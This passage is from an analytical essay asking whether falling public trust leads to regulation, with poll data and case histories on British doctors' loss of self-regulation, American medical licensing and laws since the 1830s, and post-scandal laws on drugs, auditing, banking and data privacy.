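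The best evidence that doctors lost public trust is the fall in their poll rating from 91% in January 1999 to 87% in February 2000. The second poll took place days after Shipman's conviction and five months before the government proposed the oversight council. Ipsos' *Public Still Regards Doctors As The Most Trustworthy Group* reports that the fall was statistically significant, but that teachers and professors had lost almost as much. The other 15 groups fell by about two points on average, so about two points of the drop were specific to doctors. Trust was back at 91% within two years, before Parliament had passed the law. The dip may have hastened the proposal of 2000, but it can hardly explain the more drastic changes of 2007 to 2009.

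MORI also asked how satisfied people were with the way doctors did their jobs, which is closer to the issue at Bristol, a scandal about competence rather than truthfulness. The share who were satisfied was 91% in January 1999, 90% in 2000, 89% in 2001 and 91% in 2002. The scandals made more difference when a question first reminded people of recent bad publicity. According to Ipsos' *Doctors Win Overwhelming Vote Of Confidence From Public*, the share who then said that most doctors did their job well fell from 89% in 2000 to 84% in March 2001, soon after the Alder Hey report. Some of the fall may be due to a change in the reminder, which mentioned stories of doctors helping people to die in the first poll and the retention of organs at Alder Hey in the second.

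In 2002 MORI tested whether reminding people of medical scandals changed their view of doctors. It mentioned Bristol and Alder Hey to about half of its sample and told the rest only that doctors sometimes had unfavourable press. Ipsos' *The Public's Trust In Doctors Rises* (2002) reports that 88% of the first group and 89% of the second thought that most doctors did their job well. The comparison understates the effect of scandal to some extent, because both groups had heard that the press criticised doctors and most people probably already knew about Bristol.

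The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, paid for the yearly polls from 1999 to 2005. It had an interest in good results for doctors, and it could choose which questions to ask and how to publicise the answers. But newspapers had already paid for the question on truthfulness in 1983 and 1993, and journalists and politicians scored badly on it in the BMA's interviews.

### People who trusted doctors still wanted checks

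In June 2005, while Donaldson was reviewing the system, MORI asked the public whether trust in doctors made regular checks on them unnecessary. In Ipsos' *Majority Of Family Doctors And Public Support Doctors' Assessment Every Few Years*, 78% disagreed, although 91% had said in February that they trusted doctors to tell the truth. 93% thought it important to check every doctor's competence every few years. About half wanted knowledgeable lay people to take part in the assessments, while 40% preferred to leave them to doctors.

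Most people had not been campaigning for this change, because they thought it had already happened or had never considered it. Ipsos' *Support For Doctors' Assessments* reports that 56% said they knew nothing about how doctors were assessed, and almost half assumed that regular assessments already took place. Their support for checks therefore seems to reflect a belief about how any responsible job should work more than a loss of trust. That support still meant ministers could tighten regulation without offending the public.

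Members of Parliament also trusted doctors. MORI interviewed 102 MPs in late 2003, and Ipsos' *Trust In Doctors* (2004) found that 89% trusted doctors to tell the truth, close to the public's 92%. Three quarters of the MPs thought doctors focused on patients rather than on themselves. Neither the public nor MPs had lost trust in the profession in the years before the white paper, so the simple version of the distrust explanation fails its hoop test.

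### Why scandals mattered even though trust held

Dixon-Woods, Yeung and Bosk (2011), in *Why is UK medicine no longer a self-regulating profession?*, explain the loss of self-regulation without relying on a general fall in trust. In their account of the social contract, the profession had to vouch for every member. It did this collegially, through training, shared values and the good opinion of colleagues. This was enough to keep most doctors good, but it did not work on the few who could not meet their obligations or did not care about them, and the health service's own management was too weak to catch those few.

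A guarantee of this kind can fail while trust in the typical doctor stays high. If 99.9% of the 273,854 doctors on the register in 2015 had been safe, about 270 would still have been dangerous. The MORI question is about doctors in general, so a person could answer yes and still be appalled that nobody stopped Shipman. Ian Bogle, the BMA's chairman, said of the 2001 poll that patients wanted action against individual bad doctors but did not draw false conclusions about the others.

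Dixon-Woods and colleagues include "huge public anger" among the causes of reform. They also list a coalition of critics whom people were now willing to listen to, changing social attitudes, and politicians who had favoured more intervention and stronger management since the early 1990s. In their view, the scandals provoked the reforms and made them legitimate, but would not have led to reform under other conditions. After all, the profession had been vulnerable to bad doctors since the nineteenth century without losing its powers.

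The timing and scope of the reforms support much of this account and suggest a wider government programme. The government announced clinical governance, which made hospitals responsible for monitoring the quality of care, in December 1997, six months before the GMC's ruling on Bristol. In 2000 the trade magazine Personnel Today reported that the monitoring of doctors had already "begun a complete transformation", and quoted Donaldson's view that the health service's arrangements for dealing with poor performance were "highly unsatisfactory". The oversight council of 2002 also covered dentists, nurses and other professions that had had no case like Shipman's, even though 94% of the public were satisfied with nurses' work that year.

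The reforms of 2007 to 2009 have a clearer link to one scandal. The Department of Health attributed its proposal to end self-regulation to the Shipman Inquiry, several other prominent cases and Donaldson's review, which was a response to the inquiry. Seven years passed between Shipman's conviction and the white paper, long enough for most of the public to lose interest, but the inquiry kept ministers' attention on the matter with a series of reports. Ministers may have had other, unpublished reasons, but no step in this sequence required a fall in trust.

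### Whether people lost trust in the regulator

The best defence of the original claim is that the public lost trust in the GMC rather than in doctors. The GMC had given people reason to distrust it by letting Shipman keep his licence and taking years to act on Bristol. Irvine told the Bristol inquiry of "growing public concern" about how the GMC and the royal colleges, which set standards in each specialty, regulated doctors. According to him, many people thought these bodies were secretive and ineffective and protected doctors at patients' expense.

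Irvine was well placed to know, but he cited no poll and was trying to persuade a reluctant profession to change. No poll seems to have measured public trust in the GMC at the time. In its 1999 and 2002 surveys for the BMA, MORI asked about family doctors, consultants and the people who run hospitals, but not about the regulator. Most people in 2005 knew nothing about how doctors were assessed, so probably few had held an opinion of the GMC and then changed it. Recent surveys that cover the GMC have found that public confidence in it is high.

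Complaints to the GMC are another possible sign of distrust. In The Independent's *Complaints against doctors expected to hit new record*, the council forecast a record year and said a loss of public confidence had reached "crisis point". Chamberlain found that enquiries to the GMC rose from 1,503 in 1995 to 9,624 in 2014. But they kept rising long after the reforms, and trust in doctors was slightly higher in 2013 than in 1997. Chamberlain attributes the increase to a greater willingness to question medical authority. People may also complain because they expect the regulator to act, so more complaints could be a sign of trust in the GMC.

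The clearest loss of confidence was among doctors. *BMA gives thumbs down to regulatory body* (Richmond, 2000) reports that the BMA's annual meeting voted by an 80% margin that it had no confidence in the GMC "as presently constituted and functioning". The same meeting reaffirmed its support for self-regulation. Its main complaint was that cases took two years to come to a hearing. The GMC had 160 doctors waiting and had turned its members' dining room into a second courtroom. According to Personnel Today, the vote gave the government an opportunity to end self-regulation, because ministers could now point out that doctors had rejected their own regulator.

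Distrust could plausibly have mattered in that way, but it was doctors' distrust rather than the public's. Doctors' trust can change independently of the public's. In a survey that the BMA (2025) presented to its annual meeting, only 16% of doctors had confidence in the GMC's ability to protect the public, and 82% wanted a new regulator, although the public's confidence in the GMC was still high that year. A vote at a doctors' conference is therefore no substitute for the missing polls of the public.

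Politicians might also have acted because they believed that public trust had collapsed, whether or not it had. In 2001 Bogle warned that constant talk of eroded confidence could become "a self fulfilling prophecy". In 2007 Finlay Scott, the GMC's chief executive, said that self-regulation had served patients well but was no longer credible and would not command public or political support. However, the BMA published reassuring poll figures every year, so anyone in government could easily have found out what the public thought of doctors. Ministers' private papers would show whether they had looked at the polls and what they had made of them.

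### O'Neill's doubts about the crisis of trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2002, when talk of a crisis of trust was common and Shipman was a standard example. O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that there was not "very good evidence that we trust less". People's answers to a pollster have no consequences for them, and to answer they have to average judgements they would normally keep separate. Someone might trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack. O'Neill thought behaviour was a better guide, since patients who said they distrusted hospital consultants still wanted operations and were cross when hospitals delayed them.

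O'Neill accepted that behaviour proves little where people have no alternative. This weakens the example, because a patient who needs heart surgery can refuse it only at great risk. The polls that O'Neill was suspicious of are more direct evidence of trust in doctors. In February of that year, they had put it at 91%, equal to its highest level until then.

O'Neill also argued in the lectures that the usual remedy for distrust could make matters worse. Governments had responded with targets, audits and compulsory record-keeping. The stated aim was to make professionals answerable to the public, but these controls made them answerable mainly to regulators and government departments. Doctors spent time on records that they could have spent listening to patients, and they practised defensively in case of complaints. O'Neill reasoned that trust should have revived if the new accountability worked,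 yet reports of mistrust had multiplied as the controls grew.

British doctors are a reasonable test of that last argument, because they came under much stricter control after 2002. Trust in their truthfulness did not fall for a long time, standing at 92% in 2009 and 93% in 2019, when revalidation had been running for almost seven years. The complaint about paperwork has more support. In MORI's 2002 poll, 61% of people agreed that doctors spent too much time on paperwork and too little seeing patients, though they evidently did not blame the doctors for it.

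Trust has fallen since then, from 91% in 2021 to 85% in 2025. The switch to telephone interviews cannot explain this, because both polls came after it. Some of the decline was not specific to doctors, as the other 24 groups in both polls lost three points on average. The rest came about a decade after the last of the big reforms, so it could not have caused them, and the long gap makes it less likely that they caused it.

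## Distrust and regulation in American medicine since the 1830s

American doctors have lost far more public confidence than British doctors, so their history is a better test of what follows a fall in trust. In the 1830s and 1840s, hostility to the profession helped end medical licensing in most of the states that had it, which left doctors with less regulation. Confidence in the leaders of medicine dropped again after 1966, and Congress passed two laws that tightened control over doctors and medical researchers. But the first steps towards both laws came before most of the drop.

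### How states came to abolish licensing

By 1825, 16 states, about two-thirds of the total, had medical licensing laws, according to *Professionals and populists* (Habinek and Haveman, 2019). Most states let their medical society decide who could have a licence, so the profession regulated itself with legal backing. In most of these states, unlicensed doctors could not sue patients for unpaid fees, and some states also fined them $5 to $25.

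Doctors of the time gave people good reason to distrust them. They bled patients and dosed them with calomel, a mercury compound, and the treatment sometimes killed. Rival healers offered gentler remedies. Followers of Samuel Thomson, a self-taught healer, used native plants, while homeopaths gave medicines so diluted that they were often little more than water. Homeopaths also kept careful records, which showed that fewer patients died under their care. In 1833 a New York newspaper called doctors' wigs, gold canes and unreadable prescriptions "a cloak to ignorance and legalized murder".

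Politicians had their own reasons to attack the medical profession. Andrew Jackson's Democratic Party campaigned against monopolies, above all the Bank of the United States, and Jacksonians denounced the professions as "licensed monopolies". Many states repealed their licensing laws or exempted rival healers from them. Just before the Civil War, doctors still had licensing powers only in New Jersey, North Carolina and the District of Columbia.

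Habinek and Haveman tested what drove the repeals, using records from every state up to 1860. They compared the timing of repeal with the populist candidates' share of the state's vote in the last presidential election and with the number of medical colleges that rival healers had opened there. Every extra ten percentage points of populist vote raised the chance of repeal in a given year by 37%, and each extra rival college multiplied it by almost 19. Both estimates are rough because the data contain only 12 repeals. The standard errors are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 9% to 73% for the vote, and with a multiple of anywhere from about three to 135 for a college. The effect of the vote held in every check, but the effect of the colleges was not statistically significant in one version of the analysis.

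Votes for Jackson are a poor measure of distrust in doctors, because many of his voters resented privilege in general and may not have objected to medicine in particular. Habinek and Haveman conclude that in many states politicians imposed a free market in medicine from above. The rival healers' magazines, a sign of how actively each group campaigned, had at most a weak effect on repeal. People also kept going to ordinary doctors. By 1860 the country had more than 55,000 of them, the most per head in the world. Distrust of doctors probably helped bring about repeal, since it brought patients and students to their rivals, but the wider revolt against monopolies better explains when repeal happened.

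Repeal ended doctors' legal privileges without creating an outside regulator. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, people who distrust an industry vote to have the state control it. In 1840s America, the existing controls belonged to the doctors whom voters distrusted, so distrust gave voters a reason to abolish those controls. Whether distrust leads to more rules or fewer therefore depends partly on whom people think the existing rules protect.

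### Who brought licensing back

After the Civil War, ordinary doctors, homeopaths and eclectics (who borrowed treatments from several schools) gradually stopped fighting and lobbied together for new licensing laws, which nearly every state passed. Some states set up a separate board for each group, while others set up a single board with separate examinations. Since 1847 the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation, had forbidden its members to consult with such rivals. Members who joined the campaign openly defied the ban, and the association dropped it in 1903.

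West Virginia passed the first effective licensing law after its medical society pressed for one. Frank Dent, whom the state had convicted of practising without a licence, appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the law in 1889. The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, which excerpts the historian James Mohr's book about the case, describes the law as one of the most significant events in American medical history.

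Organised doctors clearly wanted licensing, but there is little evidence that the public demanded it. Habinek and Haveman describe no popular movement for licensing like the one that had helped to end it, though they cover this period only briefly. The results of licensing also fit Stigler's theory that occupations seek regulation to keep out competitors. Small colleges could not keep up as licensing requirements and educational standards rose. The number of colleges for ordinary doctors fell from 160 around 1900 to 95 in 1920, and the number for homeopaths fell from 22 to six.

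Licensing may even have come before trust. In *Changing Medical Organization and the Erosion of Trust*, Mechanic argues that public trust let American doctors gain autonomy, and that they earned that trust by controlling entry and enforcing high standards of education and ethics. Medicine also became much more effective in these decades, so licensing alone cannot explain the public's trust.

### Confidence in the leaders of medicine after 1966

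Two series of polls cover the next large fall. Both report the share of adults with "a great deal of confidence" in the people running medicine, though some Harris surveys used the wording "in charge of running". The Harris figures below come from the Harris Poll's *Confidence in Congress Stays at Lowest Point in Almost Fifty Years* (2012). The General Social Survey (GSS) figures come from the National Science Board's *Public confidence in institutional leaders, by type of institution* (2020). The averages are calculated from the same tables and cover the eight other institutions that appear in every Harris column and 11 others in the GSS.

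| Year | Harris: medicine (%) | Harris: eight others (%) | GSS: medicine (%) | GSS: 11 others (%) | Regulation and scandal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 73 | 45 | | | Federal policy on ethics review (February) |
| 1970 | | | | | Proposal for review organisations (July) |
| 1971 | 61 | 25 | | | |
| 1972 | 48 | 27 | | | Exposure of the Tuskegee study (July); review law (October) |
| 1973 | 57 | 31 | 54 | 28 | |
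| 1974 | 50 | 30 | 61 | 31 | National Research Act (July) |
| 1975 | 43 | 24 | 51 | 23 | |
| 1976 | 42 | 20 | 54 | 26 | |
| 1977 | 43 | 25 | 53 | 29 | |
| 1978 | 42 | 25 | 46 | 22 | |
| 1979 | 30 | 23 | | | |
| 1980 | 34 | 22 | 53 | 23 | |

Between 1966 and 1971, public confidence in medicine fell 12 points in the Harris polls, while confidence in the other institutions fell about 20. Any explanation of medicine's decline in those years therefore has to start with the causes that affected all the institutions. Harris found a fall specific to medicine only after 1971. By 1980, medicine had lost another 27 points and the other institutions another two or three.

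The GSS shows no such collapse in the 1970s. Confidence in medicine was one point lower in 1980 than in 1973, while the other institutions had lost four or five points. Smith compared the two series up to 1977 and found that confidence in medicine declined in both, with large fluctuations, and that the Harris figure was usually about four points lower. But in early 1973, when the two surveys were about a month apart, the Harris figure was higher, with 63% expressing a great deal of confidence in medicine compared with 55% in the GSS, after Smith had adjusted the GSS sample to resemble Harris's. A change of several points from one year to the next may therefore mean very little.

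The long decline is better established. By 2018 the GSS figure for medicine was 37%, 17 points below its 1973 level, while the other 11 institutions had lost five points on average. It was 33% in the 2022 survey, according to *Diverging trajectories of trust in healthcare and on-line information seeking* (Heumann and Steinhubl, 2026). The Harris series fell further, to 22% in 1993, then partly recovered to 44% in 2000 before dropping to 34% in 2012.

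### The review law of 1972

Professional Standards Review Organizations were groups of local doctors who checked, for the federal government, whether the care it paid for through Medicare and Medicaid was necessary and of good quality. Medicare insures older people and Medicaid covers people on low incomes; both began paying for care in 1966. Senator Wallace Bennett announced the proposal for the review organizations in July 1970. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Background Material Relating to Professional Standards Review Organizations* (1974), Bennett said the committee's investigations of the two programmes had shown an urgent need to control both the quality and the amount of care.

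*Public Law 92-603* (U.S. Congress, 1972) is largely about money. It allows the programmes to pay for a service only when it is medically necessary, and for a hospital stay only when the patient could not be treated effectively as an outpatient or more cheaply in another kind of facility. Neighbouring sections deal with hospitals' costs, the processing of claims and unnecessary admissions. *Legislating Medicare Fraud*, a history of the law, traces it to evidence that soon after the programmes started, some doctors and hospitals began to exploit them. Later research has attributed about 10% of the programmes' annual cost to fraud and overuse.

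Cost control explains this law better than public distrust does. Bennett proposed it 13 months before Harris found that 61% of adults still had a great deal of confidence in the leaders of medicine, more than twice the average for other institutions. The sharp drop to 48% came too late to have prompted the proposal. That figure probably comes from a survey that Smith lists as taking place during the 1972 presidential campaign, shortly before the law passed, and its sample left out most older people who neither voted nor registered. Senators did distrust some doctors, but they had learned about them from the programmes' own records, which fits the theory that elites lose faith first.

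Rising costs may also have been a common cause, since voters' worry about medical bills could have both pushed Congress to act and lowered confidence in medicine. There is good evidence today that costs and distrust are linked. Blendon and Benson report that in 2019 about two-thirds of Americans considered the prices charged by doctors and other health professionals a major cause of high health costs. They think the profession's failure to deal with costs is one reason people distrust its leaders. For 1970 the link is only plausible, and a voter could have wanted cheaper care without doubting doctors' honesty or skill.

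Medical groups saw the new organisations as an unprecedented intrusion, but doctors still did the reviewing, so the law kept self-regulation and added outside supervision. The organisations lasted about ten years. When Congress voted in 1982 to replace them with a new kind of review body, Harris found that 32% of adults had a great deal of confidence in medicine's leaders, well below the level when the law passed.

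### Tuskegee and the National Research Act

From 1932 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors did not tell the men what disease they had and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in July 1972. The Senate held hearings the next year, and in July 1974 the National Research Act set up a commission to write ethical principles for research. The act also required institutions applying for federal health research money to have a board that reviewed studies on people.

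The law's main requirement was older than the scandal that seemed to produce it. In February 1966 the surgeon general, who headed the Public Health Service, told institutions receiving its research grants to have a committee review the ethics of each study on people before it began. Officials were worried about cases such as one in 1963, in which researchers injected live cancer cells into elderly patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the injections contained. Harris took its first confidence poll, also in February 1966, and found medicine at 73%, the highest figure in the series. Officials therefore imposed ethics review on researchers when the public had great confidence in medicine.

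Officials did not apply their doubts to their own study. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, began to object to the Tuskegee study in 1966, but in 1969 a panel made up mostly of doctors decided that it should continue. Insiders' knowledge was enough to produce a rule for other institutions, but it took a public scandal to end the officials' own misconduct at Tuskegee and turn the rule into a statute.

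The polls give little sign that a general loss of trust came in between. Harris's figure for medicine was 13 points lower in 1972 than in 1971, and the 1972 survey probably came after the exposure, but nine of those points were back within a year. In the GSS, confidence rose from 54% in 1973 to 61% in the spring of 1974, a few months before the act passed. No later GSS figure is higher. (Blendon and Benson date this peak to 1976, but the National Science Board's table puts it in 1974.)

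National polls could easily have missed distrust among Black Americans, who had the most reason to feel it. They made up about 11% of the population in 1970, so a 30-point fall in trust among them alone would have lowered the national figure by only about three points. Blendon and Benson report that 35% of Black adults today have a great deal of confidence in medical scientists to act in the public's interest, compared with 43% of white adults, though many things besides Tuskegee could explain the difference.

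### Were policymakers more hostile than the public?

With both laws, officials and legislators seem to have acted on their own doubts. Schlesinger (2002) is one of the few researchers to have measured such doubts directly, using 1995 data on the attitudes of the American public and of policy elites, meaning people who make or influence policy. The study examined why the medical profession had lost so much political legitimacy and influence over the previous 30 years. Many writers had speculated about the causes, but few had tested their explanations against data.

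In a statistical analysis, Schlesinger found that elites were more hostile to medical authority than the public was, and that medicine had lost legitimacy with the two groups for different reasons. A reform that reassured patients might therefore do little to win over legislators. In the same analysis, the views that most threatened the profession's legitimacy were doubts about doctors' competence, a belief that doctors were not altruistic, and a lack of confidence in the profession's political influence.

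The first result only partly supports the theory that elites lose faith first, because data from a single year cannot show which group changed its mind earlier. Elites may have been more sceptical all along, or they may have turned against doctors well after the laws of the 1970s. Public confidence was also low in 1995, when Harris found that 26% of adults had a great deal of confidence in medicine's leaders. Hostility to professional authority is also different from distrust. A congressional aide might trust doctors to treat patients honestly and still think that Congress should decide what Medicare pays for.

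The gap is not universal. In 2003, British MPs trusted doctors almost as much as the public did. A few years later, MPs ended the profession's control of its own regulator.

### Since the pandemic

Two years after the last of those Harris polls, *Public Trust in Physicians* (Blendon, Benson and Hero, 2014) repeated the warning that if a profession lacked public trust, others would make many of its decisions about patient care.

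Trust in doctors rose briefly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and then fell steeply. The Community Voice (2025), a Kansas newspaper, reports that the share of Americans who rated doctors' honesty and ethical standards "high" or "very high" in Gallup polls was 65% in 2019, 77% in 2020 and 53% in 2024, the lowest since the mid-1990s. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which drew on surveys of 443,455 adults in all 50 states, found a larger drop on a different question, from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024.

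Doctors' ratings have since recovered slightly. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* reports that 57% of Americans rated doctors highly in December 2025, above the record low for this question but eight points below the 2019 level. Much of the decline since 2019 was general, because the average for the 11 professions Gallup asks about every year had dropped from about 35% during most of the 2010s to 29%. Opinion had also divided by party, with Democrats 16 points more likely than Republicans to rate doctors highly.

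The 12-point fall between 2019 and 2024 would meet the ten-point test suggested earlier, under which regulation must be introduced by 2029 to count. So far, state legislatures have both loosened and tightened the rules.

Some states have limited the power of their medical boards, which license and discipline doctors and are usually made up mostly of doctors. California passed a law in 2022 that let its board discipline doctors for giving patients false information about COVID-19, and repealed it the next year after a federal judge blocked it. In 2023 Florida barred its boards from punishing doctors for what they say in public about health care. Tennessee and several other states have also made it easier for doctors trained abroad to get a licence, mainly to relieve shortages.

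The toughest new rules concern particular treatments. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, more than a dozen states banned most abortions, usually with prison sentences for doctors who break the law. More than 20 states have banned some or all medical gender transition treatment for minors since 2021. Both are clearly external regulation, because legislators overruled doctors' judgement. But the campaign against abortion is decades older than the recent fall in trust, and both sets of laws reflect partisan disagreement about the treatments themselves. Lower trust in doctors may have made the bans easier to pass, but it was probably not their main cause.

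Florida's law has more in common with the repeals of the 1840s. Its supporters distrusted the profession's leaders and the boards that enforce its standards, so they gave individual doctors more freedom from both.

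## Other industries, including distrusted ones that escaped regulation

Histories of regulation usually start with a law and work back to its causes. Distrust nearly always turns up, because the public distrusts many industries at any given time. Suppose people distrust 30 of a country's 40 industries, and over ten years the government regulates six of those 30 and two of the other ten. Distrust made no difference, since the government regulated a fifth of each group. But someone who studied only the eight regulated industries would find that the public had distrusted three-quarters of them.

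Looking for a fall in trust instead of a low level does not solve this selection problem. Confidence in most American institutions has fallen since the 1970s, so almost any recent American regulation followed a long decline. Solving the problem requires including cases where regulation did not follow, such as industries that lost the public's trust but kept writing their own rules.

Lists of scandals have the same flaw, because people best remember the scandals that led to laws. Lee told Grossmann that Culpepper and Lee's book deliberately concentrates on the unusual scandals that brought reform, to learn how reform can happen. It compares them with a few that changed little.

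### A poisonous medicine and the drug law of 1938

In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children in the United States, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful new drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and had tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that selling an untested drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining stock only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. Congress passed a much stricter law the following June.

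The drug bill was more than four years old when people began to die, although Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call it a "commonplace assertion among scholars of regulation" that new laws follow tragedies like this one. Cavers, who helped write the first draft, describes the bill's progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, obtained President Roosevelt's approval for a new law early in 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill on 12 June. Most of the ideas came from FDA officials who had learned the weaknesses of the 1906 law by trying to enforce it, which fits the theory that insiders lose faith first.

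Pollsters did not yet ask about trust in industries, so the public's role is harder to judge. A bestselling book of 1933, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, had attacked unsafe products, and women's organisations lobbied for the bill throughout. Yet Cavers thought most people had never heard of the bill. The New York Times put it on the front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill.

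The deaths probably did more to strengthen the law than to bring it about. Cavers saw little reason at any stage to doubt that Congress would pass something, and the long fight was over how much of the bill would survive. After the deaths, Congress added to the bill a requirement that companies satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it. The bill had stalled, and Ballentine says the deaths hastened the final vote. Congress again passed a pending drug bill in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad.

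Cavers thought that fear of losing trust also restrained the bill's opponents. In his view, the food, drug and cosmetics industries were strong enough to kill the bill but held back to protect the goodwill they had won from customers through years of heavy advertising. An outright victory might have convinced customers that the companies could not withstand regulation. If he was right, trust can influence regulation before trust falls, and no poll would detect that influence.

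### Enron, WorldCom and American auditors

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. Like British doctors, American auditors lost control of their own discipline, but in their case trust fell first. From 1977, a private board funded largely by the profession oversaw accounting firms' reviews of one another's work. The board had no legal authority, as the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* explains.

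In late 2001 Enron, America's seventh-largest company, admitted overstating its earnings and went bankrupt six weeks later. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting and other services than for auditing. Moore's *Public: Major Auditing Reforms Needed* reports Gallup polls in which the share of Americans who rated accountants' honesty and ethics "high" or "very high" fell from 41% in November 2001, just before the bankruptcy, to 32% in February 2002. Business executives' ratings also fell nine points, but those of nurses, college teachers and advertisers hardly changed, so the decline was not general. On a different question, *Health Care, Lawyers, Energy and Accounting Suffer in Public's Eye* (Newport and Carroll, 2002) found that positive views of accounting fell from 47% to 31% in the year to August 2002, the largest drop among 24 industries.

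The February poll also shows that people who distrusted auditors were more likely to want major reform. Among those who were very confident that accounting firms' reports were accurate, 27% wanted major reforms or a complete overhaul of auditing. The share was 45% among the somewhat confident, 70% among the not too confident and 87% among those with no confidence at all. But most people were at least somewhat confident, and Moore's figures imply that they made up more than two-fifths of those who wanted major reforms or an overhaul.

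The fall in trust came a few days before Republicans in the House of Representatives introduced a bill on 14 February, but probably after the first official proposal. On 17 January Harvey Pitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had suggested a new private body to oversee auditors. Stronger ideas had come earlier. Congressional inquiries had examined auditors' failures in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2000 Pitt's predecessor had tried to limit the consulting work that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Congress rejected that attempt, when 38% of the public rated accountants' ethics highly.

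The House passed its bill in April with the accounting profession's support. A tougher bill by Senator Paul Sarbanes nearly stalled. According to the SEC Historical Society, Sarbanes had to cancel a committee vote in May because he lacked support, and after the committee approved the bill in June, Senate leaders could not find time to debate it before September. On 25 June, the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had overstated its earnings by more than $3.8 billion. *WorldCom disaster seals the fate of US accounting firms* (The Independent, 2002) reported that three weeks before the debate, there had been doubts that the bill would reach the Senate floor. It passed 97–0 on 15 July, and the president signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The act created a board to inspect and discipline auditors. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants.

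Public anger mattered to the people behind the bill, who had worried that it would fade by September if share prices recovered. But share prices may have mattered as much. The law professor Romano (2005) notes that the main American share index had lost more than a third of its value in a year, and that senators cited the falling market as a reason to act. An election was also approaching, and the scandals had destroyed the accounting lobby's political influence. Romano cites research by Stuart Banner showing that most new securities regulation in the United States and Britain has followed a market crash. A crash and a series of frauds would both lower trust in auditors and alarm senators, so they are a likely common cause of the distrust and the regulation.

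Chance also helped shape the law. Seven months before Enron's bankruptcy, one senator left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate. Sarbanes then replaced Phil Gramm as head of the committee that handled the bill. Gramm was a champion of deregulation, and his wife was on Enron's board. If he had stayed, the law might well have been weaker, even though public distrust would have been much the same.

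Accountants' ratings were back at 39% by 2005, according to CPA Trendlines' *Gallup: Accountants Recover Pre-Enron Reputations* (2005). The new board may have helped, though ratings would probably have recovered somewhat anyway as people forgot about Enron.

### Goldman Sachs and the Dodd-Frank Act

Trust in American banks fell further than trust in accountants, and it did not recover after Congress acted. Gallup found that the share of Americans with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in banks was 49% in 2006 and 41% in 2007, then fell to 32% in June 2008 and 22% in 2009 as the financial crisis spread. Serious work on a new law began during this decline. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, first discussed reform with the new Obama administration on 2 February 2009, according to The New York Review of Books. The House passed its bill that December.

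In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can block a bill. Republicans blocked the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act three times in the last week of April 2010 (Coates, 2010). On 27 April, a Senate panel questioned executives of the investment bank Goldman Sachs for about ten hours. Senator Carl Levin read out emails in which its staff disparaged investments that the bank was selling to clients. Republicans then let the Senate debate the bill, and it became law in July.

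Culpepper and Lee see the hearing as the turning point. In the book that Prospect reviewed, they write that nobody in Congress changed their mind about the bill's contents, but opposing it had become politically damaging. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, they also found that the hearings gave the media a clear story, with Goldman and its chief executive as the face of finance.

The polls support part of this account. *Record-High 36% of Americans Lack Confidence in Banks* (Jacobe, 2011) puts confidence in banks at 22% in 2009 and 23% in 2010, so a new fall in trust cannot explain why the Republicans stopped blocking the bill. The hearing made the public's existing distrust harder to ignore, but Republicans had also been using the delay to seek concessions and might soon have given way even without the hearing.

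Distrust is an even less certain explanation for why Congress wanted a law at all. The banking system had nearly collapsed, and any government would have wanted to prevent a repeat, whatever voters thought of bankers. The law did not restore trust quickly. In June 2011, a year after it passed, confidence in banks was still 23%, and a record 36% of Americans had very little or none. In 2018 Congress loosened some of the rules for a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

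### The Snowden leaks and privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies can do with personal data, also struggled as a bill. Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, proposed it in January 2012. By June 2013 members of the European Parliament had received more than 3,000 amendments, many of which originated with American technology companies. The member in charge of it was close to despair, according to Prospect.

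Four days after he said so in a newspaper interview, the press published the first stories based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They revealed that the agency had been collecting ordinary people's data from large technology companies. Reding presented the bill as Europe's answer, and in March 2014 only ten members of the Parliament voted against it. The EU adopted the final text in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. The leaks helped the bill because it had already been drafted and dealt with a related problem, but the law does not cover intelligence agencies' work on national security, so it did little about the conduct that Snowden had exposed.

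The same leaks had much less effect on American privacy law. Culpepper told Grossmann that the Obama administration had no bill ready in 2013 and was in an awkward position because the NSA worked for it. By the time officials drafted a bill, they were trying to repair relations with the technology companies and consulted them closely. The bill relied so heavily on self-regulation that privacy campaigners rejected it, while the companies wanted no law at all, and it failed.

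A later case in California showed that a scandal could lead to regulation in the United States when a proposal was already waiting. In 2018, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart was collecting signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot when news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. State legislators expected voters to approve the measure, so they passed their own law, which would be easier to amend.

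### The Medical Council of India

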